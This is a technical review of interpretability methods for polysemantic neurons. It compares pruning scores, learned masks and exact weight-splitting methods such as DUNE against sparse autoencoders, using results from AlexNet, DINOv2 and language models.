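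Even a carefully measured IoU is a poor guide to what a subnetwork does. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, extracted circuits for nine language tasks from GPT-2 and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Overlap and performance were strongly correlated, at 0.86 when IoU counted units and 0.83 when it counted connections, but moderate overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a unit IoU of 0.58. The category circuit recovered about 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only about 20% on categories. IoU can't show this difference because it gives one number for each pair.

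Low overlap can also arise when two subnetworks do the same job, as with the two masks learned for GPT-2. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds similar redundancy in vision transformers and suggests thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of one true circuit. Low overlap is therefore weaker evidence about conv5:9 than the loss of cylinder responses in the terrier subnetworks and of terrier responses in the cylinder subnetworks. The overlap only indicates where in the network the two computations diverge.

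### A circle detector that also splits

Separate subnetworks would prove polysemanticity only if filters with a single concept didn't have them. Hamblin and colleagues tried the method on conv4:53, which appears to detect concentric circles. They drew a set of 90-degree arcs that varied in radius and rotation, placed them in the filter's receptive field, and recorded its activation for each one. The filter responded positively to most of them.

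They then picked one arc that activated the filter strongly, extracted a subnetwork for it, and tested that subnetwork on all the other arcs. It still responded to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second subnetwork, extracted for an arc at another rotation, showed the same selectivity for its own rotation. The IoU of the two subnetworks was below 0.1 across all layers. The filter seems to detect circles by combining arc detectors that each cover one orientation and many sizes.

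Hamblin and colleagues next replaced the arcs with right-angled corners, which resemble arcs enough that they might have partly activated the filter. But the corners pushed its activation below zero, so the filter actively distinguishes circles from squares. They could also split the inhibition by angle, again with an IoU below 0.1. However, a subnetwork extracted for one corner also preserved the inhibition from corners rotated by 90 degrees, but not from corners rotated by 45 degrees. They suggest this happens because convolution applies the same line detectors at every position. Rotating a corner by 90 degrees keeps its two line directions and shifts one of the lines.

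| Comparison | Response to the other images | Kernel overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Terriers and metal cylinders | Degrades earlier | High in the first layer, lower later |
| Random halves of both groups | Preserved about equally | High in every layer |
| Arcs at different rotations | Lost | Below 0.1 |
| Arcs of different sizes, same rotation | Preserved | Not reported |

Most people would describe arcs at different rotations as parts of a circle, so conv4:53 represents one concept by the usual standard. Yet it splits at least as cleanly as conv5:9, although the overlaps aren't directly comparable because the arc subnetworks came from single images and the terrier and cylinder subnetworks came from groups of crops. Separability alone therefore can't prove that a filter is polysemantic.

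Olah and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in InceptionV1. Over three layers, the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in a neuron that detects heads facing either way. Some connections bypass these pathways. Pruning with left-facing dogs would probably isolate one pathway, but the neuron wouldn't usually be called polysemantic for that reason, since both pathways detect dog heads. Pruning can show that the network computes two concepts separately, but not that the concepts are unrelated.

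Failure to separate two concepts is also hard to interpret. The concepts may share a feature, but unrelated concepts can also pass through the same polysemantic channel several layers upstream, so removing its kernels damages both responses. Or the gradient scores may have ranked the kernels badly.

### Later tests on other filters and categories

The student project by Anand and colleagues comes closest to a replication. It also used an AlexNet trained for sparsity. In one filter in the last convolutional layer, the top 1,000 activations for dogs and the top 1,000 for stripes initially overlapped. Extracting subnetworks for dogs with ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE moved the two distributions apart, and FORCE moved them furthest. Anand and colleagues report the same trend in three more filters.

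They judged the separation by eye and report neither kernel overlap nor a random-split control. Their conclusion that a neuron's concepts arise through statistically independent processes goes beyond the evidence, because different connections can be enough to produce each response even if the two computations share their early layers and influence each other.

*PURE* offers indirect support from three other networks, all ResNets, in which it clustered the contributions of the previous layer. One neuron's images separated into lipstick and boars, which suggests that the two activate it through different connections. Another neuron's images separated into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which look more like two versions of one concept. *PURE* didn't remove any connections, so it doesn't show that either response would survive without the connections used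 for the other.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) applied a version of the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet category. The researchers were at Harvard, and two of them had worked on the original study. Each circuit leads to a different unit, so the experiment doesn't split a polysemantic filter, but it provides far more cases for studying where computations diverge. The overlap between category circuits ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

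In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025), most pairs of circuits were highly similar and only some were clearly separate. The circuits had an average "sparsity" of 45.3%. Whether that is the share of connections kept or removed, about half remained, so considerable overlap would occur by chance.

A later version produces much smaller circuits. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, rank positive and negative connections separately so that pruning doesn't upset the balance between them. Their circuits keep 6% of the network. On average, they keep about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, which is the first fully connected layer.

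The median connection in the sixth layer appears in just 3 of the 1,000 circuits. If each circuit keeps 5.2% of the layer, the average connection must appear in about 52, which means a minority of connections are used for a great many categories. Random selection would put the median near 52 as well, so the decline in sharing with depth isn't only a side effect of smaller circuits.

These circuits are slightly more accurate than the full network, and many of the 2025 circuits did far better than it at their peak. A circuit that outperforms the original doesn't reproduce its behaviour exactly. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suspect that pruning removes interference from competing categories. Hamblin and colleagues' test on conv5:9 is stricter in this respect, because any change in activation, including an increase, counts as an error.

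The direct evidence on polysemantic filters comes from a few cases, nearly all in one kind of network. Researchers selected those filters because their images clustered well, and the penalty used in training may have made the computations easier to separate. The results might also differ with another training run. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned small networks that had learned several subtasks, keeping only what one subtask needed. Whether this reliably removed another subtask depended heavily on the random seed used for training.

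## Learned masks compared with pruning scores

The experiments that split the terrier and cylinder filter used only pruning scores. Anand and colleagues tried both scores and a learned mask on the same polysemantic filters and concluded that the mask works better. However, they gave the mask a different objective from the scores, which may account for much of the mask's better results.

### Four filters in AlexNet

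The main example is the filter that responds to dogs and stripes. Anand and colleagues call it unit 255 of layer 10 because they number other operations as well as the five convolutions. Two of the three other filters are in the same layer, and one is in the layer before it. Anand and colleagues extracted dog subnetworks using continuous sparsification as well as the three gradient scores.

FORCE and the learned mask separated the dog and stripe activations the most, so the claim that the mask works better depends on its smaller subnetworks. The masks consistently kept 3% to 7% of the network, while the pruning scores reportedly stopped working when less than 10% was kept.

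It is even uncertain whether the mask gives a smaller circuit, because it applies to individual weights while the scores rank whole kernels. A few percent of the weights can be spread over a much larger share of the kernels, so the mask's circuit diagram could have more lines than the diagram of a subnetwork with 10% of the kernels.

Anand and colleagues report that the learned mask sometimes substantially changed the filter's activations on images it wasn't trained on. This is unsurprising, because the mask has a parameter for each of the almost two million weights upstream of a filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Very many masks could separate a few thousand images, and the loss doesn't constrain how the filter responds to any others.

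The feature visualizations were also hard to read. Those for the stripe subnetwork showed more alternation, as hoped, but many contained artefacts that resembled neither concept, and most had large white spots. Anand and colleagues suspect that the clusters were too small or the subnetworks too sparse. Their printed examples come from ActGrad subnetworks, which keep many more connections, so these images don't show what the learned subnetworks detect.

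### Objective and search

A pruning method has an objective that defines a good subnetwork and a procedure for searching for one. Anand and colleagues changed both at once. They used a preservation objective for the scores and a contrastive objective for the mask, then judged every method by how well it separated dogs from stripes.

In the four-connection neuron, for example, the connections contribute (3, 0, 0.5, 0.4) to the activation for the dog and (0, 3, 0.5, 0.4) for the stripes. Keeping the two connections with the highest SNIP scores for the dog lets through some of the stripe response.

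Now suppose the target of the score is the dog activation minus the stripe activation. The scores become (3, −3, 0, 0). Keeping only the connections with positive scores leaves the first, so the neuron responds to the dog and not to the stripes. This works only if the score keeps its sign. SNIP uses the absolute value, which would rank the first two connections equally, and a neuron that kept both would respond equally to both pictures.

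A learned mask with a preservation objective, however, does no better than SNIP. Let the loss be the change in the dog activation plus a penalty of 0.45 for each connection kept. Deleting the second connection doesn't change the activation, so the mask drops it. Deleting the fourth changes the activation by 0.4 but lowers the penalty by 0.45, so the mask drops that too. Deleting the third would change the activation by 0.5, which is more than 0.45, so the mask keeps it.

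| Objective | Search | Connections kept | Dog activation | Stripe activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the dog response | SNIP score | 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Preserve the dog response | Learned mask | 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate dog from stripes | Signed score | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Separate dog from stripes | Learned mask | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |

In this neuron, the entire gain comes from the objective. The search can matter more in a real filter, where connections in several layers interact and scoring them separately can be inaccurate. Anand and colleagues didn't try a contrastive score or a mask with a preservation objective, so we can't tell from their results how much the objective and the search each contributed.

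The two kinds of search are also closely related. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) prove in *Matryoshka attribution* that the first training step of their mask-learning method gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, a gradient score averaged over a range of partly masked networks. Any advantage of learning over that score must therefore come from later steps, when the gradients reflect which connections the mask has already weakened. A researcher could measure this advantage by comparing the ranking after one step with the ranking at the end of training.

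### Why the scores failed below 10%

Hamblin and colleagues preserved terrier activations with far fewer than 10% of the kernels, and one of their whole-filter circuits kept only about 0.1%. Oddly, the same scores failed below 10% for Anand and colleagues. Broken paths probably do not explain this failure, because Hamblin and colleagues' ActGrad circuits lost every path to the target only when they kept 1% of the kernels or fewer.

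Hamblin and colleagues judged each subnetwork by comparing its activations with the originals, whereas Anand and colleagues looked for separation between two concepts and don't define what counts as effective. If pruning shrinks all the activations by the same factor, their correlation with the originals doesn't change, but the gap between the activations for dogs and stripes shrinks, which may look like a failure on a plot.

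The studies also tested different filters, and some filters tolerate much heavier pruning than others. The 0.1% circuit belongs to a filter in the third convolutional layer, which has fewer layers upstream than the filters Anand and colleagues tested. The percentages may not be comparable either, because Hamblin and colleagues count only kernels that can influence the target, while Anand and colleagues don't specify what they count. The 10% limit therefore applies to a few filters judged by an informal criterion, not to pruning scores in general.

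### Separate connections and statistical independence

Separate subnetworks don't establish the statistical independence that Anand and colleagues infer from them. Two signals are statistically independent if the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Extracting subnetworks doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure how often the signals occur together across many images. For example, signals for wheels and windows can reach a car detector through separate connections even though wheels and windows usually appear in the same photographs.

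A contrastive objective can also hide what the concepts share. In the four-connection neuron, the third and fourth connections together contribute 0.9 to the dog activation of 3.9 and the same amount to the stripe activation. A mask trained to separate the pictures deletes both connections. The resulting dog and stripe subnetworks share no connections, although the original neuron uses these two for both pictures.

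A researcher could test for independence by running both subnetworks on a large random sample of images and checking whether a strong response from one makes a strong response from the other more or less likely. The result would depend on the images as well as the network. A set with many dogs on striped rugs could make the two responses dependent even if the weights stayed the same.

### Learned masks and gradient scores in language models

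Larger comparisons come from language models. Their target is usually the model's answer on a task, not the activation of one neuron, so they are indirect evidence about splitting a filter. In some of them, though, both methods have the same objective.

Gao and colleagues compared learned masks with a pruning score by looking for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss on simple Python tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. The pruning baseline kept the units with the highest gradient attribution to that loss. Learned masks found much smaller circuits at every target loss. Since both methods aimed at the same loss, this is good evidence that the search method can affect the size of the circuit found.

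The learned masks were tuned extensively, though, whereas a gradient ranking has little to tune. The first of the 256 tuning runs for each model and task generally gave poor results, but the results improved dramatically by the end. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the scale and offset of the pruned network's final outputs, which can improve the loss without a better choice of units. The learned circuits still contained a few units with almost no effect, which the researchers removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

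A benchmark for circuit-finding methods gives a less favourable picture of learned masks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections. They replace the signals on removed connections with those from another input and calculate

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with everything removed, and $m$ is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the alternative. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does.

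Mueller and colleagues summarise the ten results in two ways. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so it is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. The model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases with any departure from the full model and fits a preservation objective better. The table shows the model distance, where lower is better. In the recipient task, the model must identify who receives something in a sentence.

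| Method | GPT-2, recipient task | Qwen-2.5, recipient task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Measured effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient score (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradient score averaged over five steps (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The averaged gradient score generally did best across the benchmark. The learned mask was close on the recipient task but worse on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory to run on the larger models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the measured effects did badly partly because they were slow to compute, which led the researchers to use fewer examples, and partly because they treat each connection separately. They add that the learned mask still didn't come first, even though it is fitted to many connections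 together.

However, these averages give very little weight to small circuits, where Anand and colleagues claim learned masks have an advantage. A method whose circuits failed completely at 5% of the connections or fewer, but matched the full model at 10% or more, would have a model distance of only about 0.07.

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared individual circuits in GPT-2. They tested EAP against three learned methods, including one of their own and DiscoGP, by Yu and colleagues. The table shows each method's results on the recipient task and its reported computing time and memory.

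| Method | Accuracy | Attention heads removed | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (gradient score) | 0% | 19% | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Edge Pruning (learned mask) | 95.2% | 43% | 46 minutes | 33 GB |
| DiscoGP (learned mask) | 93.1% | 59% | 49 minutes | 18 GB |
| Haider and colleagues' learned mask | 95.8% | 76% | 6 minutes | 6 GB |

The gradient score failed completely here but reached 90.3% on a task about pronouns and 97.1% on one about comparing years. DiscoGP reached only 61.5% on the year task, although Haider and colleagues note that it removes components differently, which limits the comparison. EAP's high memory use is avoidable because it comes from loading the whole dataset in one batch. Gradient scores add up over examples, so smaller batches would give the same ranking.

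Arora and colleagues developed a learned method that doesn't need a separate run for every size. It gives each component a score $s_j$ and draws a random size $k$ at every training step. The mask value is

$$m_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the method chooses $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to $k$. Training over many values of $k$ produces a single ranking that works for every size.

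On the benchmark's leaderboard, this method has an average performance ratio of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. That is impressive for an objective that rewards performance, but anyone trying to preserve the original response would count it as a large error. Arora and colleagues trained the method to increase the same difference in raw scores that the benchmark measures. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, makes a similar point about their circuits.

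Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit's output favors the correct answer. It gives equal weight to each tenfold range of sizes, so small circuits matter much more. By this measure, their standard method beats integrated gradients or comes close to it, depending on the kind of component. Two older mask methods, each trained at one fixed sparsity, did worse than a plain gradient score. Training those masks at many sizes helped, but they still did worse than a single learned ranking and took about 50 times as much computation.

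Methods other than mask learning can also search more carefully than a pruning score does. *MechRL* (2026) compares methods by the size of the smallest circuit that recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour. ACDC, which prunes a circuit by testing its connections one at a time, found the smallest circuit for nine of ten behaviours, but a gradient score needed far less compute. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) finds that the differences between several ranking methods disappear once circuits contain about 400 features or more, because circuits that large include most of the important features whichever method is used.

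These results suggest that a better search helps mainly when the circuit has to be very small. An averaged gradient score often comes close to a learned mask, and a badly tuned mask can do worse than a simple score.

### A fair comparison on one filter

A fair test on the dog and stripe filter would pair each objective with each kind of search, as in the table for the four-connection neuron. All four versions should remove whole kernels and use the same images. The researcher would then compare them at several sizes, including some well below 10%, and count only kernels that still have a path to the filter.

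Each concept's images would need to be split into three groups: one for extracting subnetworks, one for choosing settings such as the penalty weight, and one for the final test. The test should also include images of neither concept, because the learned masks changed the filter's behaviour on those images. Both methods should get similar computing time for tuning. Otherwise, a learned mask may perform better only because the researcher tried hundreds of versions of it.

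Two measurements would replace judgement by eye. The deviation from the original activations on new dog images would measure how well the subnetwork preserves the response. The AUROC, here the probability that a random dog image activates the filter more than a random stripe image, would measure how well the subnetwork separates the concepts. A subnetwork can do well on one measurement and badly on the other. The researcher should repeat the procedure with different image samples, from different random starting points and on many filters, including those whose clusters look less clean.

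Even then, a high score may not identify the best circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same method and shows that a standard faithfulness score can be higher for the circuit that behaves worse in new tests.

### Choosing a method

Gradient scores usually need less data than learned masks. Arora and colleagues, testing whole attention heads and layers, used between 100 and 1,000 examples for gradient scores and 3,000 for the two older mask methods, although their own learned ranking needed only 500. UGS's published settings for learning masks over connections use between 7,200 and 114,000 text sequences. A cluster of terrier crops may contain only a few dozen images, fewer than any of these methods used.

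Repeatability is harder to judge because a method can find the same circuit every time even though others would work just as well. Haider and colleagues found very similar circuits from five random starting points, but Chen and colleagues found two very different masks that both worked when they penalised overlap between masks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

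Scores can also account for some interactions. FORCE recomputes the scores as the network shrinks, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) approximates the effect of removing several components together by changing how gradients pass through attention.

For a filter with a few hundred crops per concept, a signed contrastive score is a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute and has few settings. A learned mask over whole kernels is worth the extra work if the score gives poor results at small sizes and enough images remain for testing.

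| | Pruning scores | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|
| Target size | The researcher chooses it, and one ranking covers every size | The penalty usually sets it indirectly, and most methods need a new run for each size |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass per image, repeated for scores computed in rounds | Many training steps, often with many tuning runs |
| Data needed | Often a few hundred examples | Often thousands |
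| Repeatability | The same images give the same ranking, but different images can change it | Also depends on the settings and sometimes on the random start |
| Interactions captured | Few, unless the method recomputes or corrects the gradients | More, because each step uses the current subnetwork |
| Risk of overfitting | Lower, though incidental features of the images can affect the ranking | Higher, especially with a contrastive objective and a mask over individual weights |

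## Dividing a neuron's incoming weights among its concepts

A terrier subnetwork, whether found with a pruning score or a learned mask, only approximates the original filter's response to terriers and discards its response to cylinders. Another approach keeps every weight. It replaces the neuron with several units, one for each concept, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among them so that their outputs add up to the original activation. Only the connections from the layer directly below change.

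This works because a neuron adds up its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, so any division of the weights gives the same total. The difficulty is deciding which unit should get which weight. *DUNE* and Hesse and colleagues both assign weights by contribution, the amount each input adds to the neuron's activation on images of a concept. *PURE* also uses contributions, but only to group the images, and leaves the neuron unchanged.

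### Two copies and a shared remainder

Hesse and colleagues split channels that are important for two unrelated classes, such as the one for digital clocks and cauliflowers. They use the same two vectors as in their cosine test, one per class, which list each input's average contribution on images of that class. They count an input as a cauliflower input if its average contribution is larger for cauliflowers than for clocks by at least a chosen factor. They identify clock inputs the same way and treat the rest as shared.

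They then make two copies of the channel. The clock copy loses the weights from cauliflower inputs, and the cauliflower copy loses the weights from clock inputs. Both copies still contain the shared weights, so adding the copies together would count those weights twice. A third copy contains only the shared weights, and subtracting it corrects the total:

$$w = w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} - w^{(s)}$$

Here $w$ is the channel's original list of weights, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$ are the lists for the two concepts, and $w^{(s)}$ is the shared list.

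Hesse and colleagues choose the factor automatically for each channel by trying several values and keeping the one that makes each copy respond most strongly, relative to the other copy, to images of its own class. They compare absolute activations, so a copy that falls to −20% of the original activation on the wrong concept is scored the same as one at 20%.

The table shows how strongly the copies responded, as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

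| | Images of concept 1 | Images of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy for concept 1 | 114% | −9% |
| Copy for concept 2 | −21% | 125% |

The separation is clear, though the figures exclude images on which the original channel mattered little to the class, at most a quarter of the total. The negative values must come from before the ReLU, which would have replaced them with zero.

Values above 100% show that the inputs for one concept slightly suppress the channel's response to the other. Each copy is the original channel minus some weights, so if the first copy reaches 114% on its own concept, the weights it lost must have contributed −14% there. A preservation objective would count the extra 14% as an error, but here the other copies cancel it exactly.

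The two copies' percentages add up to 93% on the first concept and 116% on the second, so the shared copy should contribute about −7% and 16%, if all the values come from the same positions in the images. These totals are small, but large positive and negative contributions may cancel out within them.

The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. The shared copy is also hard to interpret because it has no concept of its own.

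### Splitting without labels

*DUNE*, which Hesse co-authored, extends the idea to any number of concepts and needs no labels. Bağci, Schiele and colleagues (2026) first called the method ELUDe in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*.

For each neuron, the method collects the positions where its activation is highest. In a vision transformer, each position is a token representing a small patch of the image. The main experiment sampled two tokens from each ImageNet training image and used the top 400,000 for each neuron, about 16% of the sample.

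Each input's contribution to the neuron's total before the nonlinear function is exactly its weight times its value. The method scales every vector of contributions to the same length, so that the clusters depend on which inputs were responsible and not on how strongly the neuron responded. It then runs HDBSCAN and averages the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, the method does not split the neuron.

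Suppose there are $K$ clusters, and $r_j^{(c)}$ is the average contribution of input $j$ in cluster $c$, after scaling each cluster's average to the same length. A set of clusters $S$ wins the input if

$$\rho \cdot \min_{c \in S} \left| r_j^{(c)} \right| > \max_{c' \notin S} \left| r_j^{(c')} \right|,$$

where the margin $\rho$ is at most 1. Every cluster in the set must therefore beat every cluster outside it by a factor of more than $1/\rho$. The smallest winning set gets the weight, and its subunits share it equally:

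$$w_j^{(c)} = \begin{cases} w_j / |S| & \text{if } c \text{ is in the winning set} \\ 0 & \text{if another set wins} \\ w_j / K & \text{if no set wins.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose an input has average contributions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in three clusters, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The first cluster can't win alone, because half of 0.6 is less than 0.5. The first two clusters win together, because half of 0.5 is more than 0.1, so each of their subunits gets half the weight. If the third contribution were 0.3 instead, no set would win, and each subunit would get a third of the weight.

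The rule ignores signs, so the dog subunit gets inputs that strongly suppress the neuron on images of dogs as well as inputs that strongly excite it. The method also divides the bias, giving each subunit a share equal to the average fraction of the weights it received. The shares always add up to the original weight or bias.

For each neuron, the method tries 20 values of $\rho$ and chooses the one that best separates each subunit's activations on its own cluster from those on the other clusters. In a test on 673 split neurons, this gave a coherence score of 62.7. Using the same value for all neurons gave scores between 61.9 and 64.5 for every setting from 0.05 to 0.95, so the automatic choice saves work but isn't clearly better. Coherence fell to 50.1 only when $\rho$ was 1 for every neuron, which gives each weight to whichever cluster has the lead, however small.

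### The four-connection neuron, split both ways

In the neuron from the earlier examples, the connections contribute (3, 0, 0.5, 0.4) on the dog picture and (0, 3, 0.5, 0.4) on the stripes, so the two concepts share the last two connections.

| Unit | Weights | Dog | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| *Two copies and a shared remainder* | | | |
| Dog copy | 1.5, 0, 0.5, 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
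| Stripe copy | 0, 1.0, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Shared copy, subtracted | 0, 0, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Subunits with equal sharing* | | | |
| Dog subunit | 1.5, 0, 0.25, 2.0 | 3.45 | 0.45 |
| Stripe subunit | 0, 1.0, 0.25, 2.0 | 0.45 | 3.45 |

On the dog picture, Hesse and colleagues' copies give 3.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 3.9, and the subunits of *DUNE* give 3.45 + 0.45 = 3.9. The subunits are more selective because each gets only half of the shared weights, but neither method completely removes the stripe response from the dog unit. Pruning everything except the first connection would remove it, but would also lower the dog activation to 3.0.

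The subunits' values must be added before the nonlinear function is applied. If the neuron has a bias of −2, its activation on the dog is 1.9. Each subunit gets half the bias, so their values are 2.45 and −0.55, which add up to 1.9. Applying a ReLU to each subunit first would turn −0.55 into 0 and give a total of 2.45 instead of 1.9.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2025) accept this kind of change because they want to improve the network's accuracy, not explain the original network. They divide each neuron's weights among smaller neurons, give each one its own ReLU, and train the network further. In one test, a network with eight neurons had to learn a logical formula with eight clauses. It reached 78.7% accuracy without splitting, 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together, and 88.7% with a random split. Since even a random split raised accuracy,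 better accuracy after a split is weak evidence that the weights went to the right concepts.

An exact sum isn't evidence that the split worked either, since a random division of the weights also adds up to the original. The sum is exact even if no cluster wins any input and every subunit is a scaled-down copy of the original neuron.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually separate mixed concepts in a layer with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input. Its training loss balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity, as *DECODE* (2026) explains, so the rebuilt activations usually differ somewhat from the originals.

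*DUNE* compares the two approaches on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. It splits the layer's 768 neurons into about 6,100 subunits, and the sparse autoencoders have the same number of features. Coherence again measures how alike a unit's top images are, and predictability measures how well one named concept predicts the unit's activations.

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy | Variance reproduced |
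|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.32 | 10.79 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| Subunits | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.3% | 100% |

The subunits scored much higher than the alternatives on coherence and slightly higher on predictability. The random split scored slightly below the original neurons on coherence, so having more units doesn't explain the gain in coherence.

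Three vision-language models also compared pairs of units using the nine images that most activated each one. They preferred the subunits in 67% of comparisons, against 57% for the best sparse autoencoder and 43% for the original neurons. Semi-NMF, which rebuilds the activations by adding learned directions in nonnegative amounts, reached 78%, but using its reconstruction lowers accuracy by six percentage points.

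The sparse autoencoders might have done better with other settings. For each type, the researchers chose the version that best balanced reconstruction and sparsity, not the one with the most coherent features.

The advantage also depends on the number of subunits. With about four per neuron instead of eight, the subunits scored 28.6 on predictability, well below an Archetypal sparse autoencoder's 40.4, and the judges ranked them fourth out of six methods. This version used only the top 60,000 activations for each neuron, which may also have affected the results. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, predictability was 18.5 for the subunits, 18.2 for the original neurons and 33.0 for the best sparse autoencoder.

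Results for language models are mixed. In a small Gemma model, the method split each neuron into about 26 subunits on average. One neuron responded to text about chemistry, biology and software, and its subunits included ones for error messages, cell biology and debut albums. But when a language model was shown five passages, four of which activated a subunit, it identified the fifth only 20.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the score for the best self-trained sparse autoencoder was 28.4%.

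The score rose to 38.3% when the test used only passages that strongly activated the subunits, so the strong responses seem much more coherent than the weak ones. A sparse autoencoder still scored higher on the same version of the test, at 42.6%.

### Agreement between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that large sparse autoencoders trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs with different random starting values.

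Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important features can be the least repeatable. In some language models, a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations, and the features that make up that direction differ from run to run. Such a dominant direction also makes reconstruction scores misleading. One sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

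Exact splitting avoids the second problem because it leaves nothing unexplained. It also scored higher on repeatability on DINOv2, where the subunits of *DUNE* had an average similarity of 91.66% between runs, against 86.85% for the best sparse autoencoder. But its test was easier. The sparse autoencoders started from different random values, while the splitting method has no random start, so its three runs used identical inputs and differed only because of small numerical differences in the clustering software. A harder test would use different images for each run and check whether the same subunits appeared.

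### Removing a concept from a caption

If a subunit carries one concept, silencing it should remove that concept and little else. *DUNE* tests this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. The researchers show the model a picture of a cake and ask whether the image contains one. They then use activation times gradient to find the subunits that push the answer towards "yes", silence them, and ask for a caption.

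They did this for 2,955 image-concept pairs. Setting every subunit that favoured "yes" to zero removed the target concept from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other concepts. Doing the same to the original neurons removed the target from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other concepts.

The researchers also tried silencing fewer units and pushing activations to other values, and did the same with sparse autoencoders. Among settings that removed the target about half the time, the subunits did less damage to the rest of the caption:

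| Units changed | Target removed | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Subunits, set to zero | 54.1% | 67.0% |
| Matching Pursuit features, set to minus half their maximum | 52.9% | 60.4% |

This is better evidence than coherence scores, because it measures what happens when the subunits change. But a third of the other concepts are also lost, so the subunits are far from independent. Sometimes another concept replaces the removed one. In one example, the caption described a bird instead of the dog, and in another, a tractor instead of a train. Both count as successful removals in this test.

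### What exact splitting gains and loses

The main advantage of splitting is that the network still computes the same function, apart from rounding errors. The method has no penalty weight to balance against accuracy and no mask to round. The researcher still has to choose clustering settings, which affect the result. In one test of *DUNE*, lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 raised predictability from 28.6 to 35.6 but lowered coherence from 62.7 to 58.0. Splitting one DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU, and the split network then took about 17% longer per batch of images.

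A subunit explains only one layer. A terrier subnetwork traces the response back through the network to the image, but a terrier subunit shows only which units in the layer below feed it. If one of those units is polysemantic and contributes to both the terrier and cylinder responses, both subunits will share its weight. Splitting the lower layer as well doesn't solve this where a nonlinear function lies between the layers, because the lower subunits must merge before that function is applied, so the upper layer still receives one mixed activation.

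The subunits are also harder to read as a group than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Most of the sparse autoencoders in the DINOv2 comparison used about 20 features per token, whereas nearly all of the 6,100 subunits can be active at once, some with negative values. The method treats each neuron separately, so several neurons may each have a dog subunit. Merging these duplicates would make the layer simpler, but the sum would no longer be exact.

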